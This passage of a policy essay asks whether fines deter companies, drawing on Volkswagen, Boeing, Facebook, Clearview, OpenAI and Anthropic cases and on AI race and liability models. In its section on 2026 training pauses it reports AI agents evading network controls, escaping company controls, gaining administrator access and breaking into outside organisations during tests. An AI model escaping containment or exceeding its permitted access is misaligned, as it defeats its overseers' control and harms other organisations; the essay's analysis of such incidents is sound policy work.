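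German prosecutors later put Volkswagen's gain at about €2.3 billion, including gains by its subsidiaries Audi and Porsche. Volkswagen's own share was €995 million from 10.7 million vehicles, or about €93 per vehicle. That seems low for a company that might otherwise have had to withdraw some of its cars from sale.

Volkswagen had good reason to think nobody would find out. Regulators tested cars in laboratories, on a fixed cycle that the company's software could recognise, and Americans had been driving cars with this software since 2009. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group outside the government, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. The results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

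American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 cars that the EPA identified. But Volkswagen said in 2016 that it had expected far less, because the highest comparable fine had been $100 million for about 1.1 million cars, or roughly $91 each. The company was defending itself against shareholders who accused it of failing to warn them, so it had an interest in saying that it could not have foreseen the eventual cost. If its account is accurate, a fine at the $91 rate would have been less than the €93 gain per car, even if detection had been certain.

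Volkswagen's emissions cheating had cost it more than €30 billion by 2020, about 13 times the prosecutors' estimate of the gain. In the United States, the company agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion, mainly on buying back and repairing cars and compensating their owners, and in 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. A penalty deters if it is at least as large as the gain divided by the perceived chance of punishment (F ≥ G/p), so the total cost would be enough to deter a company that put that chance above about 8%. It couldn't deter Volkswagen because nobody there seems to have expected it.

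The threat of losing permission to sell new cars, rather than a fine, made Volkswagen confess. The company recalled the affected cars in late 2014 and claimed that a software update would fix the problem, but California's regulator tested them again and found that it hadn't. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after California and the EPA made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. That threat was immediate and near-certain, while a fine was still years away.

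Detection improved afterwards. The EPA told carmakers it would add tests they couldn't predict, and the EU began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per vehicle. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for seven years. Volkswagen stopped selling new diesel cars in the United States.

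It is less clear that Volkswagen's punishment deterred other companies. The engine maker Cummins was one of seven companies that settled with the EPA in 1998 over devices that defeated emissions tests on lorries. In January 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty over software in Ram pickup trucks from the 2013 to 2023 model years. Cummins didn't admit wrongdoing, but if the government was right, a company that had already paid for such a violation sold more vehicles with undisclosed software for years after the Volkswagen scandal. Cummins is only one company, though, and nobody knows how many others quietly removed similar software.

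### Why Boeing's settlement didn't end its safety failures

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how the software worked. As a result, the FAA left MCAS out of its training requirements, and pilots could qualify to fly the MAX with a computer course instead of time in a flight simulator.

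In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, and the Justice Department suspended its prosecution of the company for three years. On 5 January 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

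Only $243.6 million of the $2.5 billion was a criminal penalty, equal to about a day and a half of Boeing's 2020 revenue. About $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and Boeing said it had already accounted for that money in earlier quarters. The other $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families.

That penalty equalled the government's estimate of Boeing's gain, so it was no larger than disgorgement alone would have been. The estimate was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing believed simulator training would have cost. Federal sentencing guidelines gave a range of one to two times this sum, and the department chose the minimum.

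The estimate probably also understated the gain, because it counted an avoided cost but ignored any extra sales. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so the requirement mattered to buyers. If avoiding it won Boeing an extra 100 orders at a profit of $5 million each (invented numbers), those orders would have earned $500 million, twice the government's estimate of the whole gain.

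But the size of the penalty can't be the main reason for the later failure. By January 2020, Boeing had estimated that grounding the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, about 75 times the criminal penalty. Losses that large would give even a company that cared only about money a strong reason to check the bolts.

A better explanation is that the 2021 agreement required Boeing to improve its programme for preventing fraud, such as lying to the FAA, but barely addressed the poor training and record-keeping on the factory floor that caused the door panel to come loose. The agreement also didn't require an independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put a proper anti-fraud programme in place throughout its operations. Boeing disputed this.

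Economic models of deterrence also assume that somebody chooses the violation. Volkswagen's engineers chose to write their software, but probably nobody at Boeing decided to send out an aircraft without four bolts. A penalty can still help by persuading executives to spend more on training and inspection, but the effect is slower, and managers may not know where the next failure will occur.

After the 2024 accident, the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited the company to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines. The limit gave Boeing a direct reason to improve the work that had failed, because the company could not increase MAX production otherwise. By comparison, the fine the FAA proposed in September 2025 for hundreds of quality violations was only $3.1 million.

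The Justice Department settled the fraud case again in 2025. Boeing's total criminal penalty rose to $487.2 million, twice the estimated gain and the most that federal sentencing law's doubling rule allows on that estimate. Boeing also promised to spend $455 million on safety, quality and compliance. The judge dismissed the criminal charge that November, although he doubted that the deal would make Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe.

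### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier developers would probably learn from one another's fines at least as much as the paper mills did, because there are only a handful of developers and their lawyers will read every decision. The first fine under SB 53 could change behaviour across the industry. At the mills, though, more than half of the effect disappeared in the second year, so a regulator would have to keep bringing cases. With so few companies, it may not find a suitable one every year.

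The mills' results apply less well to violations that bring very large gains. A mill that exceeded its limit for a month saved a little on treatment or produced a little more paper, and the prospect of a $48,000 fine could outweigh that gain. A $1 million fine might not stop a developer that would gain $400 million by releasing a model early. Volkswagen is a closer comparison, because its sales in an important market depended on the violation.

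Compliance with AI rules can also be harder to check. A mill's permit sets a numeric limit, and a monthly report shows whether the mill exceeded it. Some AI duties, such as publishing a report by the release date, are almost as easy to check, but there is no agreed measure of whether a safety framework is adequate or a test environment is secure enough. Other developers learn less from a fine for breaking a disputed standard, because they can't tell what they would have to do differently.

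Publicity could deter AI developers more or less than it deterred the employers OSHA regulates. Engineers who can build frontier models are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, so they may have some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. Large business customers could also react as Starbucks did. However, newspapers already cover the leading AI companies heavily, so a press release would probably add less to what people know about OpenAI than it did to what they knew about a local poultry plant.

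Researchers will struggle to measure any of these effects in AI. Shimshack and Ward had 32,953 monthly observations, and Johnson could compare many workplaces on either side of a cutoff. Nobody can run a similar analysis on ten developers that each release a few models a year. Evidence about deterrence will have to come mainly from case studies and internal documents, such as a board paper that compares the cost of a test with the expected fine.

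How developers interpret the first small fine may depend on what else the state can do to them. If California fined a developer $1 million and also asked a court to take the developer's profits, competitors might expect harsher penalties to follow, as the mills did. If the state collected $1 million and closed the case, competitors might treat the fine as the price of an early release, like the parents in Haifa.

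## Have penalties changed technology and AI companies?

Technology companies have paid penalties thousands of times larger than the caps in the state AI laws. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion. The FTC said this was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any government had previously imposed.

### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

The FTC could seek a fine because Facebook was already under an order. In a 2012 settlement that involved no money, the company had promised not to mislead users about who could see their data. The FTC alleged that Facebook broke that promise, for example by letting apps collect information about users' friends. The penalty equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

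When newspapers reported on 12 July 2019 that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose by about 1.8%, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. Facebook had warned in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost, and the July rise doesn't show that the penalty cost shareholders nothing. Investors were probably relieved that the settlement left the company's advertising business alone. Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement partly because it didn't change that business, and he also thought the fine was too small given what Facebook had gained.

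The settlement came with a 20-year order, which probably changed Facebook more than the payment did. The company has to assess the privacy risks of each new product, submit to an outside assessor, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. Facebook says its privacy staff grew from a few hundred people in 2019 to more than 3,000 by the end of 2023.

In May 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order, citing gaps that the assessor had found. It proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta rejected the accusations. Some of them concerned a messaging app for children and conduct between 2017 and 2019, so they are weak evidence of how the company behaved after it paid.

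Without the penalty, Facebook would probably still have hired many privacy staff, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke and new European privacy rules took effect in 2018. It is very unlikely that it would have adopted quarterly certifications voluntarily. The $5 billion penalty and the order came together, so it is unclear how much the money added to the order's effect.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

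Clearview AI is an American company that collects photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool to search them. European regulators have fined it repeatedly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and its British equivalent.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
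| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines against Clearview total about €100 million, and PPC Land reports that the company ignored them and kept operating. Foo and Marchandon report for Reuters that, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, Clearview hasn't paid the EU fines and disregards the decisions because it has no establishment in the EU. The British fine was still in dispute in October 2025, when an appeal ruling on jurisdiction sent the case back to a lower tribunal.

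In the condition F ≥ G/p, a fine that nobody can collect has the same effect as a violation that nobody finds, so raising the fine wouldn't help. Noyb has therefore targeted Clearview's executives. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose them to prison if prosecutors act on it, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

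Clearview did change its conduct in the United States, where it paid very little. In 2022 it settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit under Illinois' biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. The difference is that an Illinois court could enforce the agreement.

Europe's fines against Clearview almost certainly didn't change which photos the company collected, but they may have changed who its customers were. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned that organisations using it could expect heavy fines. European police forces can't ignore their own regulators, so fining customers may have kept Clearview out of the European market, which fining the company itself didn't do.

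Most frontier developers couldn't do what Clearview did, because they have European offices and customers to lose. A foreign company that released its model's weights for free would be harder to fine.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

OpenAI, which had much more to lose in Europe than Clearview, responded quickly to a ban rather than a fine. In March 2023, after a breach exposed some ChatGPT users' data, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

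The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, 20 months after the breach. It alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without a proper legal basis and had failed to report the breach to the regulator. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, according to Dataconomy (2024), which implies revenue of around €750,000. However, Italian revenue is a poor measure of OpenAI's gain, because the company sold the trained models worldwide.

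In March 2025 a judge suspended payment of the fine while OpenAI challenged it, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case over to the Irish regulator at that point.

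ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can, because much of the conduct took place before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and they warn that no regulator may have jurisdiction over that conduct. They also think other foreign developers could likewise launch first and choose a regulator later. PPC Land, which summarises their argument, noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. No later ruling appears to have restored the fine.

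OpenAI made its 2023 changes before it was fined, so the fine itself did not cause them. It probably would have made them even without expecting a fine, because the ban had cut off a whole country's users.

### Do GDPR fines change what other companies do?

Italy's fine wasn't the only one to be overturned. European regulators had announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and about €2.8 billion of that was either annulled or still before the courts, according to a count by the firm Alliance Risk cited in PPC Land. The largest annulment was Amazon's €746 million fine in Luxembourg, which a court had upheld in March 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026). A year later, the judges on a further appeal agreed that Amazon had broken the law but cancelled the fine because the regulator hadn't considered whether the company was negligent.

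Noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, claims that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines on major companies. That share may rise, because companies don't usually pay while they appeal. Still, other companies would have reason to give less weight to the announced amount of a fine.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites as the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the first week, the sites shared visitors' data with about 15% fewer outside technology companies, but by the end of the year the number had returned to its original level. The first large fine, France's €50 million against Google, came in January 2019. Fear of fines therefore apparently changed behaviour before any large fine was issued, and the effect faded when none came. Websites may also have added the companies back because they had found lawful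 ways to use them, which the count can't show.

In *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (2022), Filippo Lancieri reviewed 26 studies of how companies responded to the GDPR and California's privacy law, and none found a meaningful improvement in privacy. However, the studies evaluated the laws rather than the penalties specifically, and regulators had imposed few large fines when most of the data was collected.

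*The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford et al., 2021) measured how share prices responded to 25 fines. The fined companies' shares fell by about 1% more than expected within three days, and the loss in value was usually far larger than the fine. That gives other companies a reason to comply, but the study didn't check whether they did.

The clearest change in conduct came after France fined Google €150 million in January 2022 because users could accept tracking cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Google had three months to fix this or pay another €100,000 a day. In April it began adding a "reject all" button, first in France and then across Europe. France acted under separate cookie rules, which don't require a national regulator to hand the case to Ireland. Other regulators were also pressing for the button, so Google might have added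 it eventually, but the timing leaves little doubt that the French order sped up the change.

None of this research isolates the effect of one company's fine on its neighbours' violations, which the paper-mill study could measure. Regulators in several countries act at once, and outsiders can't see most of what a company does with data.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion for pirated books

The largest known payment over an AI developer's training inputs came from a private lawsuit, not a regulator. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books could be lawful "fair use", but that this didn't excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. With a trial approaching, Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to settle. Under terms made public on 5 September, it would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for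 each of roughly 480,000 works.

Copyright law gave Anthropic good reason to settle. A jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending on how deliberate the infringement was, so the company could have owed from about $360 million to $72 billion. No frontier AI law carries a penalty close to the upper figure.

On 2 September, a week after news of the settlement but three days before the amount became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. The settlement payment was about 12% of that sum. Anthropic could therefore afford to pay, but the comparison doesn't show that it gained more from piracy than it paid, because the $13 billion wasn't a gain from piracy.

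A better comparison for the settlement is the cost of lawful copies. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files. If buying and scanning a printed book costs $20 (an invented figure), seven million would have cost $140 million, and the settlement was nearly 11 times that. A settlement of that size would cancel the expected saving if the chance of paying it was above about 9%. This estimate leaves out the time Anthropic saved by downloading the books, which could have been worth more than the books themselves.

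The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with its copies of them, but let it keep its models and the books it had bought. These terms were much milder than the FTC's deletion orders, which cover models as well as data. Anthropic said it hadn't used the pirated works in any model it released commercially. The settlement released Anthropic only from claims over past conduct, so a new download could bring a new lawsuit.

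The payment can't explain Anthropic's switch to lawful books, which began before the authors sued. According to the judge's account of the evidence, the company had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons and, in early 2024, hired a former Google executive to acquire books in bulk. It then bought and scanned millions of printed copies. Without the settlement, Anthropic would probably have gone on buying books, but it would also have kept the pirated files. Without the risk of liability, it might well have switched later or not at all.

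There is little public evidence that other developers changed their data practices because of the settlement. Several signed licences with publishers, but OpenAI had been doing that since 2023. Authors filed similar lawsuits against other companies after September 2025, which shows that the payment encouraged plaintiffs. The lawsuits mostly concern books that developers had already copied. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so a change could have gone unnoticed.

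### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

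OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests hadn't found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

No penalty appears to have followed. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and its November lawsuit doesn't seek SB 53 penalties. The case therefore shows how a developer behaves when facing an accusation and a possible fine of about $1 million per violation.

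In May, OpenAI published a second framework to explain how its practices matched California's law and the EU's code of practice for AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking the new framework. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, the framework commits OpenAI to give each model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI published no such levels for two GPT-5.6 releases or for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate test for loss of control.

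OpenAI probably wouldn't have written the second framework without SB 53 and the European code. There is no evidence that they changed the release date or safeguards of any of these models.

### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic pause training?

Both companies stopped some of their most valuable work in 2026 before any government had fined them for unsafe development.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
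| 4 August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| 20–25 September | An OpenAI agent evades network controls during training, and OpenAI pauses other training of its most capable models |
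| October | California subpoenas OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues |

The fines in SB 53 are too small to explain the pauses. In the earlier example of a model released eight weeks early, each week was worth about $48 million in extra margin. A two-week delay would cost about $96 million, or 96 times the maximum fine for one violation.

Other kinds of enforcement could have mattered more. The letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, and OpenAI paused work on Astra three days later. By then, the FTC had also reportedly begun its inquiry. A company in that position would want to show restraint before a court or legislature imposed it. But three days is a short time to plan a pause, so OpenAI may have already been deciding on one when the letter arrived.

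OpenAI may simply have been following its own rules. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the company's framework required certain safeguards before development could continue on a model with "critical" cyber abilities. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out such abilities in Astra. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, attributes the pause to the framework. SB 53 makes a framework legally binding, but OpenAI had one before the law existed, so it is hard to tell whether the company was meeting a legal duty or a voluntary commitment.

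Pressure from staff is a weaker explanation, at least on its own. After the July attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the researchers' views had been enough, the monitoring would have been in place earlier. Their views may have carried more weight after the attack proved them right. There is no public sign that many customers left either company over the incidents, although a large business client could have complained in private.

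The evidence best fits the explanation that the incidents themselves led the companies to pause work. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and the work it then stopped included such tests. OpenAI's September pause came within days of a new escape, and the company faced no new legal action in between. A developer that can't contain its agents risks damage to its own systems as well as to other people's. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical parts of the company's infrastructure.

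The effects of publicity are hard to separate from the effects of the incidents themselves, because nearly everything known about the incidents became news. If the Hugging Face attack had stayed secret, OpenAI might have fixed the test environment without stopping its training.

The September pause would probably have happened even if no government could penalize OpenAI. It is less clear whether the August pauses would have. Anthropic's is the hardest to judge because the company had both its own incidents and the states' treatment of OpenAI to consider. The pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, and another of its agents escaped the company's controls on 20 September. OpenAI's emails and board papers from early August would show what its executives were worried about.

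## Why might a developer ignore a large penalty?

A fine that exceeds the sales from an early release can still be too small to deter a developer competing for something much bigger. Suppose five equally matched companies each have a 20% chance of winning a market worth $50 billion in profit. If one of them skips a safeguard and raises its chance to 22%, its expected profit rises by $1 billion before it has sold anything. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty would have to be $4 billion to deter the company.

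Disgorgement works poorly when the gain from a violation is a better chance of winning the race. While the race is still on, there is no profit to take. Once it is over, a winner that skipped the safeguard would probably have won anyway, in about 20 cases out of 22. A court could in theory take the other 2/22 of the profit, about $4.5 billion, but nobody will have recorded the company's chances of winning with and without the safeguard. A company that skipped the safeguard and lost would pay nothing.

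### How competitors lower one another's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) is the best-known model of this problem. In it, teams of differing ability compete to build a transformative AI system. Each chooses a level of safety between 0, where disaster is certain, and 1, where disaster is impossible. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins.

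Suppose two teams know each other's ability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and each team thinks a competitor's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the follower would take almost no precautions and win, because even a small chance of a safe victory is worth more to it than losing. The leader therefore stops at 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams thought losing was only half as bad as a disaster, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. The paper also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities.

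The paper doesn't include fines, but they are easy to add. Suppose the winner expects to pay a quarter of the prize if it took no precautions, and proportionally less the safer it was. If this penalty applies to both teams, the follower won't try to win with a safety level below 0.2, because the expected penalty would exceed the value of its chance of a safe victory. The leader can then raise its own safety level to 0.5 and still win. If the penalty applies only to the leader, the follower is as willing to skip precautions as before, so the leader keeps its safety level at 0.3 and pays the penalty.

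The leader is better off when the penalty binds both teams than when there is no penalty. The value of its position rises from 30% to 37.5% of the prize, because the lower chance of disaster is worth more than the penalty costs. A leading company could therefore sincerely support fines on the whole industry while resisting a fine on itself alone.

### What a fine must take to stop a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race over many rounds. Two developers share an income each round from their current products, and the winner gets a large prize at the end. A developer that ignores safety saves money and moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but if it wins, it suffers a disaster and loses everything with probability *p*. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays better.

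When the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, developers ignore safety even though everyone would do better if they all took precautions. This happens when the risk of disaster, *p*, lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is how many times faster a developer moves without safety. If *s* is 1.5, the range is from 33% to 78%. Above that range, fear of disaster keeps developers careful. Adding developers that start out safe and then copy their competitor's last move does not improve safety.

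In the paper, a careful developer sanctions an unsafe one by slowing it down, not by fining it. It might report the unsafe developer or refuse to share knowledge, and it loses some speed itself. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both of them, careful developers that punish do better than unsafe ones throughout the range.

A fine can be put into the same model. Suppose the expected penalty takes a share *x* of whatever an unsafe developer wins. If the prize is large enough to ignore everything else, safety is the better strategy against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe when

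*x* > 1 − 1/(3*s*(1 − *p*)).

The table assumes a 60% chance of disaster and a prize of $50 billion.

| Speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one | Share of the prize that the expected penalty must take | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 33% | $17 billion |
| 1.5 times | 44% | $22 billion |
| 2 times | 58% | $29 billion |

The penalty has to be larger when skipping safety saves more time, and also when a disaster is less likely, because the developer then has less to fear from its own carelessness. If skipping safety makes development one and a half times as fast, cutting the chance of disaster from 60% to 40% raises the necessary share from 44% to 63%.

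These figures are far above the $1 billion in the opening example because an unsafe developer in this model always beats a safe one, while in the opening example it gains two percentage points. Skipping a real safeguard probably gives an advantage closer to the one in the opening example. An eight-week test rarely decides who wins a market, although a ban on a whole training run might.

Taking a developer's current income won't stop it from racing. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) use other versions of the model, in which others may discover that a developer is unsafe. Customers then reject its product, and it earns nothing in that round. If the final prize is worth $5 billion a round and current products bring in $200 million, the developer would keep racing even if customers rejected its product every time. Making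 it give up the sales from an early release wouldn't stop it either, for the same reason.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) finds that punishing every unsafe developer can make society worse off in a short race, because it slows innovation that was worth the risk. But in Han and colleagues' setup, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also killed bystanders, a much smaller chance of disaster would justify the penalty, so the finding is a weak objection to rules on catastrophic risk.

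One way to limit over-regulation is to punish only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can agree with each other to act safely and face a sanction if they break the agreement. SB 53's penalty for breaking a safety framework is similar. Under such penalties, the developers that most want to race have the most reason to promise little. Han and colleagues also consider rewarding safe developers, which in several of their scenarios speeds up development without making it less safe.

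### Making a penalty bind every competitor

Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor of New York's RAISE Act 2.0, said "It's time to rein in the AI arms race" (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). The bill would let a state office limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Such a limit is closer than a fine to the sanctions in the race model, because it slows the developer down rather than taking its money.

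A state law can bind competitors based outside the state. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the existing RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it covers Californian and Chinese companies that sell their models there.

A law can also fail to cover developers that haven't released a product. A federal bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A well-funded competitor could therefore skip safeguards while developing its first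 product without facing these penalties. RAISE Act 2.0 would close most of this gap, because its spending test includes companies that haven't released anything.

Whether Congress will let states set stricter rules is also less settled than the FRONTIER Act's text suggests. On 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the Act's sponsors, published a summary of a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast. No bill text has followed.

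Penalties are hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The United States can fine a foreign company that sells to Americans, but it has little power over one that trains its models and earns its money abroad. If such a company is close behind, an American developer can argue that it would lose the race by complying, and the example with the one-sided fine supports this argument. The strength of the argument depends on the size of the developer's lead and the length of the delay. A developer six months ahead of its nearest foreign competitor can complete an eight-week test and still be first. The argument is much stronger when the lead is three weeks, or when the rule would delay training by a year.

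Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using access to advanced chips as an incentive to comply. At home, only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Abroad, countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. This could work where fines don't, because a foreign company that ignores a fine still needs hardware. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

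Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on computing power remaining the main driver of progress, and that the institutions could take years or decades to build. Better algorithms, or ways to train a model across many scattered data centres, would weaken the plan. A country that could make its own advanced chips would have little reason to join.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Another difficulty with catastrophic harm is that a company can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects the precautions injurers take. Shavell also compared rules with liability, and favoured rules when injurers can't pay.

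Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society should want the precaution. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It can expect to save money by rejecting the precaution, even if a court would certainly hold it liable. The developer would have to be worth at least $200 billion before liability alone gave it a financial reason to spend the $2 billion.

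A high market valuation doesn't mean a developer could pay for a disaster it caused. Most of a frontier developer's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and a disaster would destroy those expectations. A company valued at $200 billion the day before might have only $20 billion left for its victims. Its shareholders would still lose the full $200 billion, so they would have a reason to be careful, but the victims could collect only the $20 billion.

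A penalty imposed before any harm occurs can be much smaller. The developer already faces $1 billion in expected liability, so a rule requiring the precaution has to add only another $1 billion in expected penalties. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, a penalty of just over $4 billion would be enough. A company worth $100 billion could pay that, but a start-up with $1 billion in the bank could not, so for small companies the state would need either a much higher detection rate or the power to stop the work. The regulator must also know which precaution to require, whereas under liability the company chooses.

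### Compulsory insurance and bonds

A government could also require developers to carry insurance. If an insurer covered the whole $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion for a developer without the precaution. The developer would spend $2 billion on the precaution to avoid that premium, provided the insurer could check that it was in place.

No insurer could write such a policy. Nuclear power has had this problem since the 1950s. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for radiological damage at the most insurance it can obtain. The cap makes it easier to compensate victims quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. The American nuclear industry's combined cover is about $16 billion. If the AI developer in the example had to carry that much, the policy would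 add only $160 million to the expected cost of skipping the precaution, so the developer would still skip it.

Insurers might still be useful as inspectors. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged operators on how they managed risk, not just on whether they met the minimum legal standard. An insurer with $16 billion at stake would want to see a developer's test environment before selling the policy. But it would have very few past losses to base a premium on, and a guessed premium would give developers little reward for being safer than average.

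A bond is a sum that the developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rule. A developer might deposit $4 billion before a training run and get it back when an outside examiner confirmed that it had followed its security plan. The deposit ensures that the state can collect the penalty, which European regulators have been unable to do with Clearview, although a bond still can't make a $100 billion company pay for $500 billion in harm.

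The drawback is that the bond ties up money. If a developer could earn 10% a year elsewhere and the deposit pays 4%, a $4 billion bond costs it $240 million a year. A large company could absorb this, while a smaller competitor might have to leave the market even if it was just as careful. The legislature could reduce the problem by letting a bank guarantee the sum for a fee, which would also give the bank a reason to watch the developer.

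### Punitive damages for the harm nobody could pay

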